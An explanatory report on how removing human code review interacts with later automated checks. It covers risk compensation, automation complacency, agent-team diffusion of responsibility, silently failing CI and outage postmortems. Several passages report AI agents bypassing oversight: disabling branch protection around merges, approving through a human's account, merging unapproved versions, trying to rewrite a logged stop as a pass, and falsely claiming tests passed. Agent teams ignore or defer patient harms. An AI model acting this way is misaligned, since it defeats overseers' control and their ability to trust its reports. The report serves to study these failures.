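Teams usually forecast what later checks will catch from errors that people and agents made while human approval was still required. The forecast will be wrong if those people and agents work differently once approval is removed, and some change is likely. After Vercel let low-risk changes merge without review, each author opened 46% more pull requests, and merging shifted towards the evening. It is harder to tell whether people also take less care because they believe a protection is in place (risk compensation), and how much of the protection this offsets.

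### Seat belts and careless driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of risk compensation, which tested whether car safety rules had reduced road deaths. The US government had begun requiring seat belts and other safety equipment in new vehicles in 1966, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without it. Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and found no overall reduction. Crashes had become less harmful but more frequent, and the rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars while causing more pedestrian deaths. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully.

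Other researchers soon disputed the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some careless driving in response to the rules, but the equipment's benefit seemed to far outweigh it.

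Cohen and Einav (2003) ran a more careful test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. If belted drivers are more reckless, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom the belts don't protect, should rise as more drivers wear them. They looked for this rise in records from every US state between 1983 and 1997, when all of them except New Hampshire introduced belt laws at different times. They used the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, because people may buckle up more where driving is dangerous, which would make a simple comparison of belt use and deaths misleading. Wearing belts reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

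Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among occupants, and most of the models showed no increase in deaths among other road users. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four models showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from a weakly enforced law to a strongly enforced one, as risk compensation would predict.

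Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", but maintains in an interview (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*) that critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not the basic theory. That is mostly fair, although Cohen and Einav's main result is also compatible with no response at all. The evidence as a whole counts heavily against the idea that people always cancel out a protection, but it is compatible with a smaller effect that varies by setting.

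A safety forecast can be much too optimistic even when careless behaviour is hard to find. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. The federal government's estimate was 5,536, about two to four times as many. Careless driving need not explain the gap, since people who wear a belt only when the law requires it may differ from those who always wore one.

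### How much carelessness would cancel a check

Suppose a later check stops 80% of errors. Out of 100 errors, 20 get through where all 100 would have got through without it. Carelessness cancels this fivefold reduction only if people make five times as many errors, because a fifth of 500 is 100. In general:

break-even rise in errors = 1 ÷ the check's miss rate

A check that misses half of all errors loses its whole benefit if errors double. With a good check, errors would have to increase so many times over to cancel the benefit that full offset is hard to believe. Even Peltzman's original result needed a much smaller response. If deaths would be 20% higher without safety equipment, 20% more danger on the roads is enough to cancel the equipment's benefit.

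The formula applies when a team adds a check where it had none. When a check replaces a person, the break-even rise is the person's miss rate divided by the check's. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so dangerous commands would have to become almost eight times as common before the replacement did worse. A team that already runs the check and removes the person has no such margin, because it gains no new protection. Any extra errors add to any the person would have caught.

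A more realistic worry is that changes in behavior will cancel part of the tests' benefit. For example, a team's developers and agents might make 100 harmful changes a month, of which its tests stop 80. The team drops its approval gate, forecasting that 20 will get through each month. If people then work faster and make 150 harmful changes, 30 will get through. If they also write fewer tests and the miss rate rises from 20% to 30%, 45 will. That is still much better than having no tests, but it is more than twice the forecast, and the team may have accepted the risk only because the forecast was 20.

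Removing human approval could also make people more careful. A developer who expects a colleague to read every change may leave some of the checking to that colleague, but might run the change once more before merging if nobody else will read it. Whether developers become more or less careful overall probably depends on what they believe the remaining checks can do, and a team could easily guess wrong.

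### Reviewers who leave the watching to a machine

People who supervise a reliable machine often watch it less closely than they should, which psychologists call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A developer who reviews other people's changes between stretches of writing code is in a similar position. A complacent reviewer relaxes because something else seems to be checking the work, whereas the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspect in reviewers of agent code comes from repetition.

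An experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured how much attention people lose. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events, but it missed six of the 100. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid might miss events and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

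On average, students who knew they had the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, so they caught 59% of them. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, so they caught 97%. A team that measured its reviewers before installing an automated check would therefore overestimate how well they would catch the check's misses afterwards.

Students who used the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the others, because it helped with the many events it did announce. In this laboratory setting, complacency offset some of the aid's benefit but not all of it. Whether the remaining gain is worth the extra misses depends on what the missed events are, and the average is a poor guide if one of them is the deletion of a production database.

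The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't seem to explain their reliance. Warning reviewers that an automated check is imperfect may therefore do little good. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Someone who approves a faulty change because an automated reviewer marked it safe is making a similar mistake.

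*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews on the same kind of task. It found no significant difference in how many wrong instructions they followed or how many unannounced events they missed. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events. Displaying "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference either. Training people specifically about these errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

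The second person in each crew had multiplication problems to solve while the pilot pressed the buttons. The result suggests that a busy second reviewer who looks at the same screen may add much less than expected, though it doesn't prove that a second reviewer is useless. The participants were students, but Skitka reports that two-person crews of pilots also made these errors in a parallel study at NASA.

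### Code review after automated tests arrive

Software projects offer a more direct comparison, because many of them adopted continuous integration years after they began reviewing code. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis-CI, then the most popular service for running automated tests on GitHub. They wanted to know whether reviewers used the help to concentrate on harder problems. After adoption, people discussed pull requests less, and a drop in updates to the pull requests couldn't explain this. Cassee and colleagues concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication.

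Reviewers may have commented less because the test service already reported some problems, such as code that doesn't compile, and not because they had become complacent. Comment counts can't show whether reviewers missed more faults, and the study didn't plant any faults to test this.

Later studies disagree even about the amount of discussion. Projects that adopted code review bots also had less of it, but It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) cautions that the researchers couldn't see emails or private messages, and that faster merging alone could reduce the number of comments. Wessel and co-authors studied projects that had adopted GitHub Actions, a newer service for running tests and other automated jobs, and found that communication increased on accepted pull requests and decreased on rejected ones. The projects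 also rejected more pull requests and took longer to accept the rest, so reviewers don't seem to have been approving changes without scrutiny.

There is also some evidence that automated tests encourage people to review. In *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, Rahman and Roy (2018) examined 578,000 automated builds and found that successful builds were more likely to attract new reviewers' comments. Projects with frequent builds also maintained a steady level of reviewing over the years, unlike projects with few builds. The builds may not be the cause, however, because projects that build frequently may simply be healthier.

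Developers mostly think automated tests change how they review code. In 58% of the 578 remarks on this in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), developers said the tests influence their reviews, and in 15% they said the tests don't. In 25 remarks, they mentioned better focus, for example on the code's logic, security or design. One developer said their team doesn't start a review until the tests pass.

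A reviewer can sensibly wait for the tests and then look for faults that tests can't find, but it is dangerous to take a pass as proof that the code is right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small tests of individual parts). A reviewer who always assumed this would catch none of the errors that the tests miss, even if the same person would catch many errors without the tests.

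Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who supervise automated systems lose the skills they need to supervise them, because they no longer do the work themselves. A developer who stops reading routine changes may know less about the code when a risky change comes up.

### When each layer counts on the others

Reviewers may also take less care because they expect other people to notice a problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could produce less security. Each extra guard might secretly help an attacker, which can create a common cause of failure. Guards may also shirk because they assume their colleagues are watching. Risk compensation can affect the rest of the organisation as well as the guards, because people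 who believe the extra guards have made a site safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Psychologists have observed such shirking in the laboratory and call it social loafing. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka describes, participants had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

A second reviewer can add nothing if each reviewer relaxes because of the other. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60% of harmful changes. Two such reviewers whose misses are independent would together catch 84%. But if each relaxes and catches only 37%, together they catch 60%, the same as one reviewer alone. If each catches less than that, the pair does worse than one person working alone. Losing more than a third of one's effectiveness is a large drop, but the students with the automated aid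 had a similar one when their catch rate fell from 97% to 59%.

In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that a larger guard force can also make new protections possible. With enough guards, a site can require two people for every critical task, so that a traitor can't act alone. Bunn notes that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons work under a three-person rule.

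Both arguments can be right, because the effect of another person depends on what that person has to do. Two reviewers who are both just asked to "take a look" can each leave the work to the other. Doing so is harder if one must confirm that a migration preserves every phone number and the other must confirm that the backup can be restored.

### Cutting two layers because of each other

Managers can make a similar mistake when they decide how much to spend on each layer. One manager may reduce human review because the tests are good, while another may drop slow tests because people review the code. Each assumes the other layer will stay as it was.

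Suppose developers and agents make 1,000 harmful changes a year. Reviewers miss half of them, and the tests miss a fifth of those, so 100 get through. One manager proposes reviewing only half of all changes, picked at random. Reviewers would then miss 75% of the harmful ones, and with the existing tests 150 would get through. Another manager proposes dropping the slowest tests, which would double the tests' miss rate to 40%. With the existing reviewers, 200 would get through. If the company does both, 300 would get through. Each manager's forecast was correct if the other check stayed the same, but neither manager would have predicted the combined result.

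This is an argument about how such decisions could interact, and there doesn't seem to be a documented case in a team that uses AI agents. But agent-written code can overload reviewers and test systems at once, as it did at Anthropic. A company in that position has reasons to cut both review and testing in the same year, and different people may make the two decisions.

### Agents that leave the checking to other agents

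An AI agent might also work less carefully if it expects its output to be checked. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each build a news recommender. The single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while the team used a language model without any explicit safeguards in 37 of 50. Even when one agent in a team noticed a problem, its warning often didn't reach the others.

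Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, because the first required catching 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. Each team had a manager agent that divided the work into eight modules and assigned each to a separate coding agent. The second task was a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting readers.

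On both tasks, teams usually produced programs that were less safe than a single agent's. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
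| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so an operator can't predict a team's behaviour from its model's capability or from its results on a different task.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was sending sick patients home. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some argued that the harm didn't need fixing, some left it to another agent, and others ignored it. These are signs of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because the others could act. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank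 from 24 percentage points to four and was no longer statistically significant.

That is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but could only observe, not control, whether they tested their work. The same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap on the news task, and that result could have been due to chance.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by making every module wait for a reviewer's approval. They tested separate reviewing agents, coding agents reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everything. None reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either.

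Appointing a safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for making sure the finished system met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. On the sepsis task, the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. A safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work raised the share by 15 points, apparently by making the coding agents more cautious, since they didn't test more often. Using both raised it by 32 points, to slightly above the level of a single agent working alone. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although teams running Opus 4.6 still scored eight points below a single agent.

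These results don't prove that agents relax when they expect a later check. Each coding agent was told to build one module, so it may have stayed within that module because it was following instructions, not because it was relying on others. In the runs with reviewers, the failure could have come from careless coding, weak reviewing or both, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The experiment also used only Anthropic models.

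No published study seems to have measured whether telling an agent about a later check changes how carefully it works. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving the same agent the same tasks, mentioning the later tests in only half of the runs, and counting the errors in its work before testing. The answer would already matter to many teams, because coding agents can often read a project's test configuration and so may have this information even if their instructions don't mention it.

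## Checks that were switched off, bypassed or misread

The argument's last premise is that the later check actually runs. Suppose a check misses 10% of the harmful changes it examines and silently skips one change in ten. Overall, it misses 19% of harmful changes, because it misses the 10% it skips and a tenth of the remaining 90%. The team may not notice, because a record can show a pass even if the check never ran, it ran on a different version of the code, a person or program misread its result, or someone changed what it tests.

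### A release check that skipped its tests

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated check that decided whether a company could release new versions of a system for detecting problems in sensor readings. One part of the check had two tests for false alarms, and another had eight tests for consistency. The test environment's database wasn't ready, so the tests that used it didn't run, including both false-alarm tests and two of the consistency tests. The check still reported a pass, and builds kept passing this way for about two weeks.

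To look for false alarms, the program counted failures only among the tests that had produced a result, and reported a pass if there were none. A test that hadn't run produced no result, so it couldn't count as a failure. This made the check fail-open, although nobody seems to have chosen that. The only outward sign of trouble was the short run time of 48 seconds, which could be mistaken for good news.

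Jeon's team added a third outcome, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The program now compares the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run. The next build failed because of the two missing consistency tests. But the repaired check still doesn't block a release when a detector runs and misses the problem it is meant to detect. Jeon reports that one detector was passing its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points, and the check would still have passed if that detector had stopped catching its problem.

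Jeon's case comes from one anonymous system, so it can't show how common such failures are. Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Illusion of Success*, looked for them in 142,387 CI jobs from 81 projects at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS. Developers reran about 11% of the jobs that had reported success, without changing the code. More than a third of these reruns came over a day later. The share of jobs that falsely reported success could be higher or lower than 11%, because developers may rerun jobs that worked and have no reason to rerun failed jobs they believe succeeded.

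Aïdasso and colleagues also read 92 public reports of jobs that were marked successful but hadn't done all their work. The most common causes were problems with output files (28%), caching errors (23%) and scripts that ignored an error code (18%). GitLab's backups had also failed silently before 2017.

Some projects merge changes without running any check. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), Cynthia, Das and Roy examined 6,819 agent pull requests that developers had accepted in public repositories up to August 2025. No check ran on 19.1% of those accepted by each project's less active contributors, or on 11.2% of those accepted by its most active contributors. Nobody could have relied on tests to catch mistakes in these unchecked changes, because none ran.

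### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

The most detailed account of such failures in a team using coding agents is *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), written by the team's technical lead. It analyses all 786 pull requests that Bashi AI merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data, and it wanted GitHub's records to show that every change had been approved and had passed its tests.

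The engineering team has three people. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. The sessions acted through Manji's own GitHub account, which could approve changes, merge them and alter branch protection. Manji links 657 of the 786 pull requests to agents, some through explicit labels and others by inference.

The company's rule allowed a change into the main branch or production only if an account other than the author's had approved it and it had passed a required check called "test". Manji used GitHub's stored records to work out whether each merge had met these conditions. A program looked for an approval of the exact final version, given before the merge and still valid when the merge happened. It then looked for a run of the required check that had started, finished and passed on the same version before the merge. The program fetched every attempt at the check because GitHub returns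 only the latest by default, and a rerun that passed after the merge could hide an earlier failure.

GitHub can block a merge only if branch protection covers the destination branch and is switched on at the time. Manji's program applied the same standard to every merge regardless of these settings, so it could find merges that GitHub could not have blocked. The results below leave out 63 updates by a bot that maintains third-party code.

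| Period and destination | Merges | Valid approval | Passing check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from October 3, into main | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from October 3, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Administrators could merge without approval during the setup period, so the low number of approvals is unsurprising. The transition week is more revealing because the team was supposed to follow the rule then. Eighteen of the 59 merges failed the recomputed test, and 17 of those went into main or production.

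The saved transcripts show that on September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Starting the next day, during an urgent security repair, scripts exempted administrators from the approval requirement just before each merge and removed the exemption immediately afterwards. Anyone who inspected the settings between merges would have seen the protection in place.

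Bashi AI had recorded an emergency change that covered 16 of the 17 merges, so the agents weren't simply defying the team. Someone approved 13 of the merges afterwards, but nobody ever approved the other four. Agent sessions made every change to branch protection that appears in the transcripts, using the same account they used to submit approvals. PocketOS had a similar weakness, because one token could delete both its data and the attached backups.

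The emergency also exposed a fault in the script that merged changes. With GitHub's enforcement off, this script was the only control left on test results. On October 1, after a rerun of a failed job, it read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required check. It then merged four pull requests, and the change log recorded them as passed. Three had failed the required check, and the check had not started on the fourth before it was merged.

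The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may have been harmless, but the script could have let a real fault through in the same way. GitHub would normally have refused the merges, so the script's error could have stayed hidden for as long as GitHub's block was working. Similarly, if human reviewers have been compensating for a broken check, a team that removes human approval may find out only afterwards.

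### Approvals whose decider is unknown

From October 3, all 263 merges into main passed the recomputed test. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub displayed each approval as an ordinary decision by the technical lead. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

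For 71 merges, nobody recorded whether Manji or an agent made the decision to approve. Sometimes Manji decided and an agent passed the decision on, and at other times Manji left the decision to the agent, so Manji warns against counting all 71 as missing human decisions. An engineer approved the other 192 merges, but that doesn't guarantee that a person read the changes carefully. One of the two engineers reported that review agents read the changes and draft the reviews, after which the engineer checks their findings and decides.

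The study covers one small firm, and only two weeks of it fall in the enforced period. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to include and wrote the paper with an AI model's help. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The study therefore can't show how often this happens elsewhere. It is still good evidence that this can happen, because most of the counts come from GitHub's records and they are unfavorable to the company.

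Such approvals can also distort comparisons like Vercel's between changes that people reviewed and changes that skipped review. A company that relied on GitHub's records would count all 71 merges as reviewed. If nobody had read some of them, the two groups would look more alike than they should, and human review would seem to add less than it does.

### Approving one version and merging another

Code often changes after someone approves it. From September 28, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because a later commit had changed the pull request. This affected a quarter of the pull requests, and reviewers approved all but one of those again before the merge. Branch protection handled this problem well wherever it applied.

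On October 14, the company's agents had split a user interface redesign into a chain of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. After an engineer had approved all eight, an agent merged the upper seven down the chain in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven merged in versions the engineer had not approved. The required check started on those versions only 8 to 11 minutes later, and all six passed.

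The agent broke no rule, because the six merges went into working branches that the company had chosen not to protect. The combined change received a new approval and passed the check before it entered main. This is a reasonable way to work if the final review is thorough. But the engineer had to approve 1,325 changed lines across 56 files at once, and Manji notes that it's impossible to tell from the records whether the engineer looked at them as closely as at the separate parts.

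A fault in GitHub itself caused a more harmful mismatch on April 23, 2026. When its merge queue handled several pull requests at once and squashed each into a single commit, some merges undid work from earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. No commits were lost, but the company couldn't safely repair every repository automatically.

Approval gates offered little protection here, because even a careful reviewer would have seen nothing in a pull request to show that merging it would delete a colleague's work. A later test of the main branch was more likely to find the damage, if the lost work had tests and they had survived. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) dates the first faulty merges to 16:05 UTC and the first public notice of an investigation to 19:50, almost four hours later.

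### When an agent reports its own result

A false pass is harder to discover if the same agent runs a check, interprets the result and writes the log. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studied nine projects and project stages in which Claude Code produced software, books and research papers. A coordinating agent gave other agents tasks and lists of the files they could change. After each block of tasks, it compared the files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if any file not on the lists had changed.

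The coordinating agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work over them only four times. It recorded other undeclared changes as clean. In one case it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script targeted the wrong row, so the original entry remained, but the agent continued with the next tasks.

Most of the 11 cases were innocuous. Six came from a program that synchronises files with the cloud, and three from changes the coordinating agent made at the researchers' request or with their permission. The study is therefore poor evidence that agents conceal damage, though it is better evidence that a team shouldn't treat an agent's own log as proof that a check passed. Abdo and Brom couldn't recompute the results, because the workflow hadn't saved an inventory for each check. Manji could, because GitHub had kept separate records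 of approvals and test runs.

Separate records also help people correct a false report. Cynthia and colleagues describe a pull request in which Copilot told a developer that all tests were now passing. CI still showed failures, so the developer sent the agent back to work. The developer eventually accepted the change with two other checks failing, so seeing a correct result doesn't guarantee that someone will act on it.

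Software can also misread a person's decision. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as ordinary ones, and the changes merged without the fix.

### When a change edits its own tests

The instructions for CI usually sit in the same repository as the code, so one pull request can change both. For example, if a test for lost phone numbers blocks the customer-table migration, the agent could edit the CI instructions so that failing the test produces only a warning. CI would then report success, and branch protection would accept the result because the required check still has the same name. The change would pass by lowering the standard it had to meet, and after the merge the lower standard would also apply to everyone else's changes.

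As Manji points out, GitHub's records show that a required check passed but not what it contained at the time, so someone who looked only at the results wouldn't see that the check had changed. Bashi AI's "test" check was a single job until October 7, when it became a summary of several parallel jobs under the same name. That change was a legitimate improvement, but a harmful edit could look the same in a list of passed checks.

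Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, measured how often agents' changes of this general kind merge without review. They used AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, two collections of pull requests from popular public repositories. About 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests changed both the application and the infrastructure that builds, tests or deploys it. Of these, 72% to 77% changed files that control CI or deployment.

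The researchers paired such pull requests with ones that changed only application code, matching them by agent, programming language, number of application files, part of the project and whether they included tests. The table shows the share that merged without any comment or review from another person.

| Collection and author | Matched pairs | Application only | Application and infrastructure |
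|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev, agents | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| MOSAIC-3M, agents | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| MOSAIC-3M, people | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In AIDev, reviewers looked at changes that could disable the tests slightly more often than at other changes, but in MOSAIC-3M they seem to have done so less often. The MOSAIC-3M result is uncertain because its 56.2% is only 45 of 80 pull requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 67%. Even the lower of the two agent figures is more than double the 19% for people's changes. The unreviewed agent changes typically merged in about half an hour.

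Among pull requests from outside contributors with no formal role in the project, 63.6% of agents' changes of all kinds received a review, compared with 82.7% of people's. The lower review rate therefore can't be explained entirely by project owners merging their own agents' work and seeing no need to comment on it.

Soualhi and Suleiman counted comments and reviews, so their data would show no review if a developer read an agent's change carefully but merged it without commenting. The records at Bashi AI could have the opposite problem, showing an approval that perhaps no person had considered.

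They also argue that a passing check provides no independent assurance once a change alters the pipeline. This is true of the tests the change affects, but a change to a deployment script may leave every test unchanged. The study didn't measure how many edits weakened a check or how many caused harm. Someone has to read an edit to tell whether it is dangerous.

The pull requests also date from June and July 2025, before today's models and before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count towards a merge. The sample includes only merged changes in public repositories, and a company with strict deployment controls may do better. AIDev lacked file lists for almost 19% of the relevant pull requests, nearly all of them by Claude Code. Matching can't remove differences the researchers couldn't observe, such as whether developers gave agents simpler infrastructure work. The range of 43% to 56% is therefore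 a warning based on these projects, not an estimate of the current rate.

Some evidence also suggests that agents do not routinely remove tests that get in their way. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) compared 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often than those without. They also had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests.

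The comparison is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but it covers test code and not the CI instructions that decide which tests run. Frequency is also just part of the risk, because a single edit that turns off an important test can affect thousands of later changes.

Requiring a person to approve pipeline edits would add little review work if these proportions held elsewhere. Requiring approval only for changes that mix application code and infrastructure would hold up about one agent pull request in 22, and including infrastructure-only changes would roughly double that number. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend such a rule for sensitive paths, and Vercel kept human review for infrastructure when it stopped requiring review of low-risk changes.

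### Whether a reviewer would notice a dead check

When a team removes an approval gate, it also removes a person who might have noticed that a later check had stopped working. Estimates from periods when the check worked can greatly understate that person's value. Suppose that a check stops 90 of every 100 harmful changes and a reviewer stops 30% of the rest. The reviewer stops three changes while the check works, but would stop 30 if the check stopped working and the reviewer was as effective as before.

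The obvious reply is that many people approve a change because they see a green mark. If the check stopped working but the mark stayed green, these reviewers would stop nothing that the check missed. There is a good deal of evidence for this. Students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without one. At Bashi AI, one engineer leaves running the tests and confirming the CI status to agents and CI. Jeon's release check stayed green for two weeks before anyone repaired it.

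Yet the same engineer also caught a misleading pass while reviewing an agent's pull request. CI had passed, but when the engineer ran a test five times, it failed three times. The change was fixed before it merged. Both of Bashi AI's engineers told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something beyond the code, such as real data or boundary values, and had added little when they only reread the code or confirmed what CI already showed. Two engineers' answers to their manager can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the reply applies much more to some kinds of review than to others.

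Aïdasso and colleagues report that silent failures usually remain hidden until a developer notices a consequence, such as a missing file or a new version that never reached production. By then the change has already merged, so discovering the failure this way doesn't depend on an approval gate and may come too late to prevent harm.

A program is better suited than a reviewer to the routine part of this work because it doesn't get tired. It can compare the number of tests that ran with the number expected, as Jeon's repaired check does. Manji needed only about a thousand read-only queries to recheck all 786 merges, so a team could repeat the recheck on a schedule. The team could also plant known faults to see whether the check still detects them. The agents must not be able to alter this second control, or they could switch it off along with the original check.

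The second control can have the same defect as the first. While writing about the failed release check, Jeon used a script to keep identifying details out of the published files. The script counted violations, and it too could report a pass without examining anything.

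## Software outages in which several controls failed together

A team that drops human approval usually relies on several later checks. If the tests miss a fault, the staged rollout may expose it, and if both fail, there is still a backup. Several large technology companies have had outages that got past every layer, and most of them published a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why. Only one of the main cases here involved an AI agent, but teams running agents now depend on the same controls that failed.

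### GitLab's four ways to recover its data

GitLab, which hosts code for software developers, lost its main database on January 31, 2017. A primary server held the live data, and a secondary server kept a continuously updated copy in case the primary failed. Heavy load that evening made the secondary fall so far behind that engineers had to delete its copy and rebuild it. One of them ran the deletion on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two of noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

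GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) lists four procedures that might have brought the data back.

| Procedure | Why it didn't restore the latest data |
|---|---|
| Copying to the secondary server | Engineers had already emptied the secondary in order to rebuild it |
| Daily database backup, stored with Amazon | The backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error, so there were no backups in storage |
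| Daily snapshots of whole disks | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the staging environment | It worked, but the latest scheduled one was almost 24 hours old |

GitLab lost only about six hours of data because an engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot by hand that afternoon, to test an unrelated idea on up-to-date data. The company restored the database from that snapshot and permanently lost later changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The snapshot was on slow disks meant for testing, so copying it back took around 18 hours.

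The failures of the four procedures were connected, although the procedures used different technology and a manager might have treated them as independent. The repair that put the primary at risk began by emptying the secondary, so GitLab had no standby copy when it needed one. The company had also left disk snapshots off because it assumed its other backups were sufficient, but the main one was producing nothing. This is close to a real case of removing one control because another exists, although no AI agents were involved.

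GitLab's backup job sent an email alert when it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so nobody discovered that both the backups and the alerts had stopped working.

A person ran the destructive command without needing anyone's approval. A colleague might have caught the mistake if asked to confirm the server's name. GitLab still chose to focus on recovery, and on making it clearer which server an engineer was using, instead of restricting what engineers could run. It argued that a safer delete command would guard against one kind of accident but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

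Backups provide one of the better arguments for later checks, because a working backup protects against data loss from causes that no approver would see. GitLab added that a company has to practise recovery regularly for backups to work. Its plans included hourly snapshots, automated tests of database restores, and a named owner for keeping data safe.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent out an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new type of detection rule, which the company had defined with 21 input fields while the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. If a rule examined the 21st field, the program would read past the end of its data and crash the computer.

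This did no harm for months because every rule of the new type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never tried to read one. On July 19, CrowdStrike released the first rule that required a specific value in that field.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All 12 used rules with a wildcard in the 21st field |
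| Stress test in March 2024 | It used a rule designed to match any value |
| Earlier releases | Four rules had worked on customers' machines, all with a wildcard in that field |
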